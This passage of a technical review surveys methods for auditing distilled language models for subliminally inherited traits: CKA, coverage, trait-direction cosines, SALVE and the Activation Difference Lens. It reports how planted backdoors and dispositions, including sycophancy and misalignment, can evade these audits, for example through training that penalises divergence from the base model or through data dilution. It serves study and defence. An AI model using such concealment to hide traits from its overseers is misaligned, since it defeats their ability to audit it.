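For the CKA experiment, Chauhan and Shah moved the teacher's starting weights away from the student's in 16 equal stages. They added a fixed random change, multiplied by a number λ that ran from 0 (identical starting weights) to 1.5 (practically independent ones). They then computed linear CKA at the second hidden layer, using 10,000 digit images as probe inputs. CKA and the student's accuracy fell together along an S-shaped curve, with a correlation of 0.98. The fall reached its midpoint at a CKA of about 0.85, and transfer had stopped entirely by about 0.70.

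Chauhan and Shah compare the teacher with the student but don't say whether they measured the student before or after distillation. At λ = 0, CKA was 0.96. Two untrained networks with identical weights would score exactly 1, so at least one of the teacher and student had been trained. If only the teacher had, the score describes the conditions for transfer, and a student that never saw the teacher's outputs would score the same. If both had, it describes the finished student, which is what an auditor would need.

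The correlation of 0.98 is weaker evidence than it seems, because increasing λ lowers both CKA and accuracy. Any other measure that changes steadily with λ would also correlate strongly with accuracy, including the distance between the two sets of starting weights. A better test is whether the same CKA score corresponds to the same accuracy when something other than λ causes the transfer to fail.

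CKA performs poorly on that test in the learning-rate experiment. The student's accuracy fell by 46 points, from 56.8% to chance, but CKA fell only from 0.96 to 0.89. In the experiment with λ, a score of 0.89 corresponded to students inheriting more than half of what they could. An auditor who had set a threshold of 0.85 based on that experiment would have flagged the fast-trained teacher's student, which had inherited nothing.

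Neither experiment included a clean student, such as one that shared the teacher's starting weights but learned from an untrained copy of the teacher, so the false-positive rate of CKA in this setting is unknown. Chauhan and Shah suggest CKA as a detection signal for this architecture and say it still needs validation elsewhere.

### Coverage: checking the first step

The theorem guarantees only that the student's first step does not point away from the teacher. Madl measures how closely that step aligns with the teacher's displacement. The measure, called coverage, is the cosine between the two, computed over the weights of the hidden layers. In the example with two weights, the student's step was (1, 2) and the teacher's displacement was (3, −1), so coverage would be 1/(√5 × √10), or about 0.14.

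Values are smaller in practice. The hidden layers of Madl's digit network contain about 266,000 weights, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine of around 0.002. A coverage of 0.04 is small in absolute terms but about twenty times the typical value for random directions.

The auditor can compute coverage before training the student, given the starting weights, the trained teacher and the inputs for distillation. Madl tested it on 54 kinds of noise, which differed in properties such as average brightness and the amount of fine detail. The rank correlation between coverage and the student's eventual accuracy was about 0.95. With transfer defined as an accuracy above 30%, which 25 of the 54 conditions reached, coverage predicted transfer with an AUROC of 0.997. Simpler measures were poor predictors of accuracy. The length of the first step had a correlation of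 −0.36 with accuracy, and the student's success at matching the auxiliary outputs had a correlation of −0.13. The second result fits Kitkana and Arora's finding that a student can imitate well without acquiring the skill.

Two further tests suggest that coverage does more than correlate with accuracy. In the first, Madl used coverage to predict accuracy for five new kinds of noise before training any students on them, and the predictions were off by 5.9 points on average. Madl had expected one of these, noise with only fine detail, to transfer little, but its coverage implied an accuracy of 81.5%, and the students reached 82.5%. In the second test, Madl blended two kinds of noise in varying proportions while holding overall strength constant. As coverage rose from 0.012 to 0.042, accuracy rose from 12% to 54%.

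The AUROC measures how well coverage separated effective training inputs from ineffective ones when the teacher's displacement was already known. The 29 negative cases were students of a teacher that had the skill, trained on noise that failed to convey it. The result therefore does not show whether coverage can distinguish students of a suspect teacher from clean students, which an auditor would want to know. Coverage was also computed without examining a finished student.

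### Coverage in pretrained language models

Madl then tried coverage on language models. Each teacher was a pretrained model, further trained to give a high probability to one chosen word, such as "seven" or "owl". The student learned to match the teacher's next-word probabilities on random text, with the chosen word left out of the comparison. Even so, the word's probability in the student's answers to neutral prompts typically rose from below 0.0001 to about 0.5 or 0.6.

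For each of two models, Madl drew 50 words without regard to how easily they might transfer, and counted a word as transferred if its final probability exceeded 0.30. On Pythia-1B, coverage had an AUROC of 0.94, although only seven words transferred. On Qwen3.5-0.8B, 20 words transferred and the AUROC was 0.49, no better than guessing. For that model, a threshold loose enough to flag 20% of the words that did not transfer would have missed 70% of those that did.

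The good result on Pythia doesn't mean that coverage measures what causes the transfer. Madl replaced the student's base model with a separately trained Pythia model of the same size. Coverage dropped from 0.29 to 0.07, so an auditor who relied on it would have declared the new student safe, but slightly more of the preference transferred than before. Across individual words, the change in coverage after the swap had almost no correlation (0.02) with the change in transfer.

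The preference transferred in a way that does not depend on the starting weights. A language model scores each candidate word by matching its final activation against a vector stored for that word. Related words have similar vectors, so a student that learns to raise the scores of "six" and "eight" also raises the score of "seven". When Madl also left the chosen word's 100 nearest neighbours out of the comparison with the teacher, that word's final probability fell from 0.49 to 0.03. Leaving out 100 unrelated words of similar frequency had no effect. Words have much the same neighbours in separately trained models, which is why changing the base model had so little effect.

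Madl does not fully explain why coverage correlated with transfer on Pythia but not on Qwen. Qwen uses the same word vectors for input and output while Pythia uses separate sets, but the models also differ in architecture and vocabulary.

The transfer of preferences through number sequences depends more on whether teacher and student share an origin. Tang and colleagues measured the share of their small Pythia students that gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than every control did. It was 97% when teacher and student came from the same model and 19% when they differed in both starting weights and pretraining data order. Among the students that met this criterion, the median gain was 35.3 percentage points in the same-model group and 0.8 in the other.

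A shared origin was not enough for strong transfer, though. Tang and colleagues also started teacher and student from the same early checkpoint of Pythia's pretraining, so the two had identical starting weights. The teachers acquired a near-perfect preference for the animal but passed on little of it, even though similarity to the teacher was greatest here.

### From digits to dispositions

The digit student starts from random weights, with no ability at the task, and learns a whole skill. A language model that comes to prefer owls keeps nearly all of its existing abilities and changes only a few answers, and such small changes have only a weak effect on CKA. Transfer is therefore unusually easy to detect with CKA in the digit experiments.

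Zhang and Chen tested something closer to a disposition. They trained a network to classify both digits and clothing, then taught a copy of it, the teacher, to confuse trousers with sandals. The student started from the original network and was trained only to match the teacher's digit outputs on digit images. In a very narrow network with four hidden units, the student made the swap about 41% as often as the teacher. That share shrank as the network grew wider and was practically zero in convolutional networks, the usual design for images. (Simulated quantum networks, the paper's main subject, passed on nearly all of the habit.) Experiments that use a purpose-built auxiliary channel therefore exaggerate how easily an ordinary network passes on a specific habit through its normal outputs.

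Language models, like small networks, can evidently inherit part of a skill, and not only dispositions. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a language-model teacher learned an arbitrary nonlinear formula that turns four numbers into four others. The student learned by matching the teacher's most likely next words, after a filter had removed digits and words related to the task. Its answers accounted for 38% of the variation in the correct outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for the best linear formula. CKA might therefore be worth testing on such students.

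A more serious obstacle is that CKA cannot detect a constant shift in a layer's activations, and an inherited preference in a language model seems to be largely such a shift. The digit skill does not transfer this way. When Blank and colleagues repeated the digit experiment but let the student adjust only its biases, the constants that each layer adds whatever the input, accuracy stayed close to 10%. CKA may have tracked the digit skill so closely because that skill rearranges the hidden layers in a way that a simple preference does not.

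## Experiments that follow the trait direction from teacher to student

CKA removes a constant shift in a student's activations when it centers them, but an auditor can measure the shift by subtraction. Blank and colleagues did this for students of teachers with known preferences and found that the shift pointed in much the same direction as the teacher's preference. This match helps explain which preferences transfer, but it is less dependable as an audit, because the auditor has to guess the trait first and a student's shift can match even if the student doesn't behave like its teacher.

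### How to compare the two directions

In the main experiments the teacher is the base model itself, either Qwen2.5-7B or Google's Gemma 3 4B, under a system prompt telling it, for example, that it loves cats. The student trains on 10,000 of the teacher's number sequences. Blank and colleagues then compute two averages over the prompts that asked for those numbers:

1. For the trait direction, they run the base model on each prompt twice, once with the cat-loving system prompt and once with a neutral one. They subtract the second activation from the first and average the differences.
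2. For the activation shift, they compare the student with the base model on each prompt, both with the neutral system prompt, and average the differences again.

They take both activations at the marker that opens the model's answer, before the model has written anything. They then compute the cosine between the two averages at each layer, and the score is the mean over all layers.

Suppose a layer has two units, the trait direction is (3, 4) and the student's shift is (2, 1). The dot product is 10 and the lengths are 5 and 2.24, so the cosine is 0.89. The cosine does not measure how far the student has moved. Dividing the dot product by the squared length of the trait direction, 25, gives 0.4, so the student has moved 40% of the way along its teacher's direction.

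The cosine rose steadily over the first 1,000 training steps for every trait that Blank and colleagues tested, while for clean students it stayed at about 0.1. That is still above chance, since two random directions among Qwen's 3,584 units typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The trait direction comes entirely from prompts about numbers, so part of it probably reflects writing numbers under an unusual system prompt rather than anything about cats.

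### Whether the shift causes the behaviour

A high cosine could be a side effect of training that has no influence on the student's answers. Blank and colleagues tested this by steering, which means adding a direction to a model's activations while it runs. Steering the base model with the student's shift induced the preference. At one layer of the student, they also replaced the part of the activation that lay along the shift with the base model's value. This removed over 50% of the trait-aligned behaviour.

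Similar changes to the teacher affected how much of its preference for cats the student inherited. After deletion of the trait direction, a cat-loving teacher wrote numbers that passed on almost none of the preference. Steering a base model along the trait direction, with no cat prompt, made it write numbers that did pass the preference on.

A system prompt is a convenient way to give a teacher a disposition, but an auditor is more likely to worry about a disposition that comes from training. Blank and colleagues fine-tuned a teacher on 400 questions and answers that expressed a love of cats. Its student named the cat 19.2% of the time after nine passes through the data. Steering the base model with that student's shift reproduced 58% of the preference, and deleting the shift from the student removed over 80% of it.

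These tests are strong evidence that the shift carries much, but not all, of the preference. However, the researchers chose the layer and steering strength separately for each test, and their choices varied considerably. An auditor who did not know what behaviour to expect could not make these choices.

Steering also predicts which preferences will transfer. For 16 animals, Blank and colleagues compared how often the steered base model named the animal with how often a trained student did, and found a correlation of ρ = 0.752 in Qwen. The steered model never named raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and none of those preferences transferred. Steering worked well for peacocks, but the student had not acquired that preference after two passes through the data, although it had after ten.

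### What the comparison demands of an auditor

The auditor needs a candidate trait and some way to compute its direction. If the teacher was the base model under a system prompt, the base model is enough, since the auditor can write a similar prompt. If the teacher acquired its disposition through training, the auditor needs the teacher's weights or has to hope that a prompt produces a similar direction. The researchers behind *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* regard even a short list of candidate directions as unrealistic in practice, and say that without the correct ones they would probably not have identified the traits in their own data. (Some methods read the shift without a candidate.)

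Candidate traits can be hard to tell apart because their directions can be very similar. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* used the image-reading model Qwen3-VL-8B and found that the directions of teachers that loved owls, cats, eagles, crimson, teal and purple had cosines of 0.88 to 0.98 with one another. A student of the owl teacher would therefore match the cat direction almost as well as the owl direction. To remove what the directions had in common, the researchers subtracted the average over the three animals or the three colours. All 30 students were then closest to their own teachers, with an average cosine of 0.31. The average cosine with the other two teachers was −0.15, but this adds no evidence, because three centered directions sum to zero and a positive match with one forces a negative average with the others.

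Blank and colleagues centered their vectors in the same way and also found that cosines were high for matching teacher-student pairs and near 0 for the other pairs. They were trying to explain the effect and set no threshold for flagging a student, so the comparison has no known false-positive rate.

### Matches without a change in behaviour

A student can acquire the teacher's direction and still behave normally. Blank and colleagues replaced the system prompt with a steering vector, had the steered model write numbers, and trained students on those numbers. Some vectors were random, and others were meant to produce baby talk or Gen Z slang but did so less than 20% of the time even in the teacher. In every case the cosine between the student's shift and the vector exceeded 0.5 within 1,000 training steps, but the students acquired a behaviour only when the vector worked well in the teacher.

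The students of the weak and random vectors are false positives in an audit of behaviour but correct detections in an audit of origin, because each did learn from a teacher steered in that direction. The peacock student suggests a third reading, in which a match without the behaviour is an early sign of a preference that more training would bring out. An auditor cannot determine which reading applies from the cosine alone.

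### Matches with the topic but not the attitude

Students whose teachers hated the trait produce a second kind of misleading match. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* measured how far a student's activations for unrelated images, such as clouds, moved towards activations for images of the trait. For cats, the direction was the base model's average activation for cat photographs minus its average for other animals. Animal and colour students moved 5.44% of the distance on average, and clean students moved −0.08%. The movement was about the same whether the teacher loved or hated the trait, as the earlier comparison for crimson showed.

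This is less surprising given that the researchers built the direction by subtracting a set of other animal photographs from a set of cat photographs. The result represents cats as a topic, but hardly any opinion of them.

A student's attitude may not match its teacher's. Students of a teacher that hated cats named the cat as an animal they loved in 39% of their answers, close to the 42% for students of a cat-loving teacher and far above the base model's 8%. The teacher's attitude did matter for owls. Students named the owl as their favourite 9% of the time if the teacher loved owls and never if it hated them. An auditor who identified the topic and assumed that the student shared its teacher's attitude would be wrong about the students of the cat-hating teacher but right about the owl students.

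Some trace of the attitude does remain in the weights. The same paper's "weight lens" takes the matrices that LoRA added to the student and scores each of 12,688 English words by how strongly those matrices write in the word's direction. For students of loving teachers, the word for the trait ranked in the top ten in all 30 cases and first in 24. For students of hating teachers it ranked far lower, but in a version that covered every layer, the top word was "disgusting" for all 19.

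The lens also separated students with a trait from clean students, with an AUROC of 1.000 over the English words. No clean student exceeded the threshold that detected 90% of the students with a trait, but ten clean students are too few to establish a low false-positive rate. The method suits LoRA students particularly well because LoRA stores everything the student learned in a small, separate set of matrices.

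### How constant the shift is

Treating the student's change as a single vector added to every input is a simplification, and *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* measured how well it holds. The researchers averaged each student's change over the text tokens of its inputs. This average had a cosine of 0.63 with the change that the teacher's system prompt causes, and it moved the student 26% of the way along the teacher's direction. The student's shift was therefore roughly 40% as long as the teacher's.

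They then examined how the change varied across 160 unrelated images. Along the trait direction, the average shift accounted for 81% of the squared change in animal students, so most of the movement towards the trait was the same for every image. Across all directions, the average shift accounted for only 44% in animal students and 32% to 39% in clean students. Most of a student's total change therefore depends on the input, but much of this input-dependent change seems to come from ordinary training.

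The shift also differs between image and text tokens. For animal and colour students, the change at image tokens had a cosine of 0.35 with the same student's average shift at text tokens. The cosine was only slightly lower, at 0.31, when the image-token changes came from other students in the same category. An auditor who measured the trait direction on one kind of input and the student's shift on another could miss a real match.

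The system prompt can matter more than the input. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen students with Qwen's default system prompt, which names the model and its maker. Students of a wolf-loving teacher named the wolf 50.4% of the time with that prompt and 12.9% without it, compared with 8.9% for the base model. For students of cat- and eagle-loving teachers, switching off the LoRA matrices only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt removed most of the effect. So the shift may be constant across questions but still depend on a few words that precede them all. An auditor should run the probe inputs with the system prompt the developer used in training, if the developer will disclose it.

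### Students of steered and prompted teachers

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* seems to contradict Blank and colleagues. It compared students of steered teachers with students of prompted teachers, using Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. When the teacher was steered, the student's shift closely matched the steering vector, with a sharp peak at the layer where the researchers had applied it. Students of prompted teachers showed no such peak at any layer, although they acquired the preference at least as well.

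Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, confirmed the result for steered teachers in four other models. When they moved the steering to later layers of the teacher, the best match in the student moved to later layers too. When they subtracted the vector instead of adding it, the student generally shifted the opposite way. The match was about as strong on everyday questions as on prompts about numbers or animals, which supports the idea that the student shifts in the same direction on most inputs.

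The disagreement is therefore about prompted teachers, and much of it may come from the choice of direction. Blank and colleagues defined the direction by the effect of the cat-loving prompt on requests for numbers. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* used the activation for "Tell me about cats" minus the average for 55 animals, which leaves only what distinguishes cats from other animals as a topic. A student could learn the first direction without coming close to the second. If so, an auditor could guess the right trait and compute its direction in a reasonable way, but still find no sign of it in the student.

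The same researchers obtained a second result that is harder to reconcile when they froze the model and trained a single vector directly on the teacher's numbers. With data from steered teachers, the vector produced the preference even more strongly than a full LoRA student did, but with data from prompted teachers it reliably failed. Morgulis and Hewitt also failed to recover a vector from prompted data in preliminary experiments. Blank and colleagues' steering tests show that a vector taken from a trained student can reproduce much of a prompted preference, so fitting such a vector to the data is evidently a different and harder task than extracting one from a student.

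*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* attributes its results to the student imitating its teacher's activations in detail, not just the general meaning of the preference. A steering vector is easy to imitate because every change in the teacher follows from one addition at one layer. A system prompt alters the activations at all layers, and a single vector may be too crude a summary of those changes. Few developers are likely to build a teacher by steering, so the close matches in students of steered teachers are a poor guide to what an audit would find.

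### Recovering the trait from the training data

Reading the number sequences and classifying them with language models did not reveal the teacher's preference, but a more elaborate search can. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, start from the fact that the teacher's numbers are most probable, on average, under the teacher's own system prompt. They therefore search for the prompt that best predicts the data. Their method, SALVE, has three steps:

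1. Put 128 trainable vectors where the system prompt would go, and adjust them until the frozen base model assigns the data the highest probability it can.
2. Ask the model to repeat its system prompt, which turns the vectors into ordinary sentences.
3. Generate many candidate sentences, keep those that best predict the data, and extend them one sentence at a time.

The recovered prompt named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs on data from teachers that loved cats, dogs, eagles or owls. One prompt described an assistant with "a profound love for cats". An earlier method that also asks the model to put trained vectors into words succeeded in 17 of 20 runs. Seven other ways of searching for a prompt never named the animal.

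Two Llama students showed very little preference for the animal after training on their teachers' numbers, but SALVE could still recover the preference from those numbers. Hu and colleagues suspected that the usual training method caused the weak transfer. When they added 16 meaningless tokens to the student's system prompt, or trained only the vectors that represent input tokens, the Llama students began to acquire the preference.

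The data can therefore contain a disposition that the student lacks, so a positive result from SALVE is a reason to test the student but does not show that the student has the disposition. SALVE needs the training data and a model that can describe the trained vectors in words, but it does not need a candidate trait. It complements the cosine, which needs a candidate trait but no training data.

Hu and colleagues also tried data closer to what developers use. They prompted a small model to be either sycophantic or evil and had it select 25,000 pairs from about 740,000 existing comparisons between a better and a worse answer. Training on the selected pairs made other models more sycophantic or misaligned, including models unrelated to the one that chose them. For almost every model tested, at least one of three SALVE runs produced a prompt from which a language model could guess the trait.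 On randomly selected pairs, the guesses almost always failed, which suggests that false alarms may be rare. However, the recovered prompts can include invented details, such as being very judgmental about carbs in a prompt that also reflected sycophancy.

### The dispute over LoRA

Nearly all the students above were trained with LoRA, usually at rank 8. Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is an artifact of this method. They trained Qwen students at many ranks and found that transfer rose and then fell as the rank increased, peaking at a different rank for each animal. The table shows the share of answers that named the teacher's animal.

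| LoRA rank | Cat | Wolf | Owl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.5% | 8.9% | 1.3% |
| 2 | 10.7% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| 8 | 39.0% | 20.8% | 10.9% |
| 32 | 12.3% | 50.4% | 16.1% |
| 64 | 10.6% | 46.3% | 21.4% |
| 128 | 1.4% | 37.1% | 13.5% |
| 256 | 1.2% | 22.0% | 2.1% |

The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer under full fine-tuning in Qwen, Llama or OLMo.

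Morgulis and Hewitt report transfer under full fine-tuning in all four of their models. They steered their teachers with vectors trained to produce the target answer, which is a stronger intervention than a system prompt. In their comparison, prompted teachers had a meaningful effect in only one of the four models, even with LoRA. Their result shows that full fine-tuning can transmit a disposition, but it doesn't directly contradict a claim about prompted teachers.

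*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* provides better evidence on prompted teachers. It used students of a cat-loving teacher to interpret the prompts of an image generator. Two fully fine-tuned students raised the share of cat pictures by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 9.9 points for LoRA students. These students trained on 100,000 number sequences, ten times as many as Nief and colleagues used. Morgulis and Hewitt also cite a post by Lawrence Feng, who found transfer at every LoRA rank after tuning the learning rate and the amount of data for each rank.

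Failures to find transfer generally haven't held up across experiments. Nief and colleagues saw almost none in Llama 3.1 8B, but *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* reports students that chose their teacher's animal almost 100% of the time, using the same model and prompted teachers. Blank and colleagues could not obtain transfer with plain gradient descent, which doesn't scale each weight's update separately as most language-model training does, but both Nief and colleagues and Morgulis and Hewitt did. The present evidence suggests that LoRA at a suitable rank makes the effect easier to produce with little data, but not that the effect is an artifact of LoRA.

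Tests that work on LoRA students may work less well on students trained by other methods. Nief and colleagues found that, at ranks below 64, the single strongest direction in the LoRA matrices was enough to reproduce most of the preference. This makes such students easier to test with a tool that looks for one direction. When Blank and colleagues trained students of steered teachers by full fine-tuning, the cosine with the teacher's vector exceeded 0.3 for every trait, compared with 0.5 under LoRA. A threshold of 0.5 chosen on LoRA students could therefore miss some fully fine-tuned ones. The auditor should measure sensitivity and false alarms on students trained by the same method as the suspect model.

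The rank also affects which students should count as positive cases. In the table, the rank-128 student of the cat-loving teacher names the cat less often than the base model. A researcher who labelled this student positive because of its teacher would count a negative test result as a missed detection, even though the student shows no sign of the preference. Labels should be based on the student's measured behaviour, with the teacher's identity recorded separately.

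## Experiments that read the activation shift without the teacher

An auditor who compares a student's activation shift with a trait direction has to guess the trait first. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) avoided this guess in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* by translating the shift itself into words. Their method, the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), needs the student and its base model, but not the teacher or the training data. An AI agent using ADL identified a preference for cats in a student trained only on numbers. This was the only subliminal student they tested, and they did not test any clean students.

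### How the Activation Difference Lens works

Unlike a crosscoder, ADL requires no training of its own. It has four steps:

1. Run 10,000 unrelated passages of web text through both models and record the activations at the middle layer for the first five tokens. Subtract the base model's activation from the student's and average over the passages. Each of the five positions has its own average, so the result is five vectors.
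2. Translate each vector into tokens, using two devices called the logit lens and Patchscope.
3. Steer the student with each vector and collect its answers to 20 everyday requests.
4. Give the tokens and the answers to an AI agent, which forms a hypothesis about the purpose of the fine-tuning.

Averaging the student's activation shift over many passages isolates the part that is the same on every passage, which CKA cannot detect. Suppose the shift on each passage has a constant part of length 1 and another part of length 5 whose direction varies at random. In the average over 10,000 passages, the constant part keeps its length, while the varying part shrinks to about 5/√10,000, or 0.05.

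The logit lens takes a vector from the middle of the model and scores tokens as the model does at its last step, by comparing that vector with each token's stored vector. If the shift is (0.5, 1), the vector for "cat" is (1, 2) and the vector for "seven" is (2, −1), then "cat" scores 2.5 and "seven" scores 0. The real calculation also normalises the shift first. The weakness of this shortcut is that it ignores the remaining layers, which may rotate and mix the information before it reaches the output (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, 2026).

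Patchscope uses those remaining layers. The model reads a short pattern of repeated items, such as "man → man", "1135 → 1135" and "hello → hello", followed by a question mark. The researchers replace the activation at the question mark with the shift and record the model's most likely next tokens. Because the pattern repeats each item, these tokens tend to name whatever the inserted vector represents. Minder and colleagues try 30 strengths for the vector and use a language model to choose the one that gives the most coherent set of tokens. Because the example words can influence the result, they also use three versions of the pattern and keep only tokens that appear with all three. Patchscope gave stronger results than the logit lens.

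Steering uses the greatest strength found at which the student's answers still make sense. The agent, OpenAI's GPT-5, then receives the top 20 tokens from both devices at each position, together with one steered and one ordinary answer to each request. It may also have a budget of prompts to send to both models. It gets no hint about the subject of the fine-tuning. A second language model, given the right answer, grades the agent's description from 1 (no correct information) to 5.

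### The cat-loving student

Minder and colleagues tested 33 models with planted changes, and only one of them was a subliminal student. Cloud and colleagues had trained it from Qwen2.5-7B on number sequences. Minder and colleagues chose it because it was the only openly available student that reliably showed its intended preference.

Patchscope ranked an arrow first, with a probability of about 95%, but this is not evidence about the student, because an arrow follows the first mention of every item in the pattern. The ten most likely tokens also included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", each with a probability of about 1% or less. Steering made the preference much more obvious. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered student offered "a cozy cat coffee". The agent had not sent the model any prompts when it concluded that the model had learned to love cats.

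This result is more useful to an auditor than a similar success with most of the other models. When ADL detects that a model trained on documents about cakes is focused on cakes, it finds something anyone could have learned by reading the documents. The cat student's training data never mentioned cats, so ADL recovered something that was not stated in the data.

This result comes from only one student. One detection in one attempt is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a sensitivity as low as 5%, and running the agent five times on the same student does not change that. The student was also an easy case, since Minder and colleagues selected it for its reliable preference.

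### Scores on 33 models

The other 32 models had learned their planted changes from text that expressed them. Twenty had trained on synthetic documents that presented false facts as true, such as that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F for a cake. Six had trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement of extreme sports, and had become misaligned in other areas too. Six played a guessing game in which they hinted at a secret word. The models ranged from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters.

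The table shows the share of models for which each agent reached a given grade. "Chat only" means the agent had ordinary answers from the models but no ADL results.

| Agent | Prompts it could send | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with ADL | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| GPT-5 with ADL | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| GPT-5, chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |
| GPT-5 Chat with ADL | 0 | 94% | 39% |
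| GPT-5 Chat with ADL | 5 | 97% | 60% |
| GPT-5 Chat, chat only | 50 | 12% | 6% |

GPT-5 Chat is a weaker model that does not reason before it answers. Its higher scores with ADL don't mean that it is the better auditor, because they come from a single run, while the GPT-5 scores are averages over five. Within each model, though, the agent with ADL did far better than the agent without it, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro produced much the same pattern as GPT-5. (The 1% for GPT-5 must count something other than whole models, as one model in 33 would be 3%.)

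A grade of 2 is easy to reach. Minder and colleagues describe it as identifying the broad objective, but for the false facts naming the rough topic is enough, and for the cat student any mention of animals would have counted. A grade of 4 for the false facts requires about a quarter of the key facts in general terms, or a tenth of them exactly. So with five prompts, the GPT-5 agent usually identified the subject of the training but identified its content much less often. That could still be useful, since an auditor who knows the subject can ask the student about it.

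The chat-only agent is also a fairly weak baseline for ADL, whose advantage is greatest when the auditor doesn't know what to ask. The agent had to discover the topic through conversation, and it did very well on the guessing-game models, whose responses refer openly to the game. A fixed set of questions about favourite animals, like the one Cloud and colleagues used, might have exposed the cat student without any access to activations.

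The auditor may not need the exact base model either. Minder and colleagues repeated the test for five false facts in each of two models, but compared each fine-tuned model with an earlier version that had not yet been through chat training. Even though the difference now also included the effects of all the chat training, the agents performed about as well as before.

### Why unrelated text reveals the training

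Minder and colleagues think the readable shift is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can improve its predictions slightly by making baking-related text more likely whatever the input. Training on such uniform data doesn't penalise this bias, so it carries over to unrelated web text.

They tested this on models trained on false facts. While a fine-tuned model was reading, they replaced the part of its activation that lay along the average shift with the base model's value. Predictions on the fine-tuning documents became worse in all three models, so the shift was helping there. On ordinary web text, predictions improved in two of the three models, as one would expect if the shift reflected overfitting. Predictions became slightly worse in the third, Gemma 3 1B, but replacing other directions there had a similar effect.

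The explanation needs some adjustment for the cat student, whose training data had no visible subject apart from numbers. Its sequences had in common their format and the teacher's preference for cats. A constant bias towards cats may have helped the student predict these sequences, for the same reason that a cat prompt makes such sequences more probable in Hu and colleagues' work. Minder and colleagues did not run the replacement test on this student, but a similar test by Blank and colleagues on other students removed much of the preference.

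The effect does not depend on LoRA, at least for false facts. When Minder and colleagues retrained three models by full fine-tuning, the traces were slightly stronger than with LoRA.

The readings depend on which token position and layer the auditor examines. The most informative position differed between models, and positions further into the text generally carried less information. Later layers gave more relevant tokens, but steering worked best at the middle layer.

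### Adding unrelated data

If uniform data causes the readable shift, more varied data should weaken it. Minder and colleagues kept 40,000 documents about a false fact and added increasing amounts of web text. Adding one part web text to ten parts documents already reduced the traces significantly. With equal amounts, no agent reached an average grade above 2 in any setting, so ADL no longer revealed more than the rough topic.

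Part of this decline occurs because dilution can also weaken the planted belief. In Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest dose of web text reduced the traces to the level of the base model, but the model also adopted the false facts less fully. The other two models lost much less of their false beliefs. Dilution was less effective at hiding bad advice. When Minder and colleagues mixed ordinary chat data into the training of the misaligned models, the misalignment persisted, and the agents with ADL still outperformed the best chat-only agent.

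Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, found no consistent effect of mixing unrelated data into the training data. They planted three habits in small OLMo and Gemma models: believing false facts about cakes, favouring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military contexts. They adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. One of their tools was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations or about the difference between two models' activations. In eight comparisons, mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data clearly lowered the oracle's accuracy twice, clearly raised it twice and made little difference in the other four. With the logit lens, mixing tended to make the habit harder to read, but many of the readings were too weak to compare.

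Neither study diluted the training data of a subliminal student, so the effect of dilution is unknown. Developers usually distil models on varied material, which ought to weaken the shift. But if the teacher wrote all of that material, its disposition may have left a slight trace throughout, and training would then favour a constant shift, as it does when a student is trained on numbers alone.

### Students that are harder to read

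*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* comes closest to a second test on subliminal students, and it also read their average shifts with the logit lens, with mixed results. When the teacher had a steering vector, the top tokens named the animal, such as "Cats" and "CAT" for one Gemma student and "owl" for a Llama student. The top tokens mostly made no sense when the teacher had a system prompt instead. The best list from a prompted teacher's student contained "adorable", "foxes" and "fox", along with a meaningless number. Another such student's list included "loneliness" and "infants". A weak preference probably doesn't explain the difference, because both kinds of teacher passed the preference on.

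These failures don't contradict the success with the cat student, because the researchers used a different procedure. They averaged over number sequences that the model was completing, not over the opening tokens of web text, and they did not use Patchscope. They also did not steer a model with the student's average shift, although such steering was enough to induce a prompted preference in Blank and colleagues' experiments. Steering is therefore still worth trying when an auditor cannot make sense of the tokens.

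Distillation can also make an openly expressed habit harder to find. Szablewski and colleagues trained students on the answers of their OLMo and Gemma models and tried to make each student show the habit as often as its teacher did. With the activation oracle, an investigator identified the habit 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models and 16.3% of the time in the students. The rate for students was 28.9% when the teacher had learned the habit from example answers and 5.6% when it had learned from pairs of better and worse answers. Steering and the logit lens showed similar declines in a smaller set of students.

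The training answers expressed the habits, and the researchers gave each student a different base model from its teacher's to prevent subliminal learning, so this experiment did not test subliminal students. The comparison is still informative because the habits were matched in strength, which makes weaker behaviour an unlikely explanation for the lower scores. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that directly trained models are easy to read partly because their training data has an unnatural style. A student learns from its teacher's ordinary way of answering, so it does not pick up that style. If they are right, success on the 32 directly trained models is weak evidence of success on distilled students.

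Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 19 of the OLMo models and found that the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of their original abilities. Its success correlated with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (0.76), and with the quality of conversation (0.61). This counts somewhat against the idea that a readable habit is a symptom of careless training. However, the sample was small, with 19 models and three habits, and differences between the habits may explain some of the correlation.

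ADL will also miss a disposition that has no effect on the texts it uses. Petrowitsch and colleagues planted backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, so that a trigger in the prompt switched on a hidden behaviour. In some versions, training penalised the model for departing from the base model when the trigger was absent. ADL then ranked words describing the hidden behaviour much lower, as did *Diff Mining*, which compares the two models' output scores. A method that reads the difference in weights was mostly unaffected, although other training changes could hide a backdoor from it.

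The problem can arise even if no one intends such concealment. In Nief and colleagues' students, the preference for wolves depended largely on a system prompt, which plain web text lacks.

### The unknown rate of false alarms

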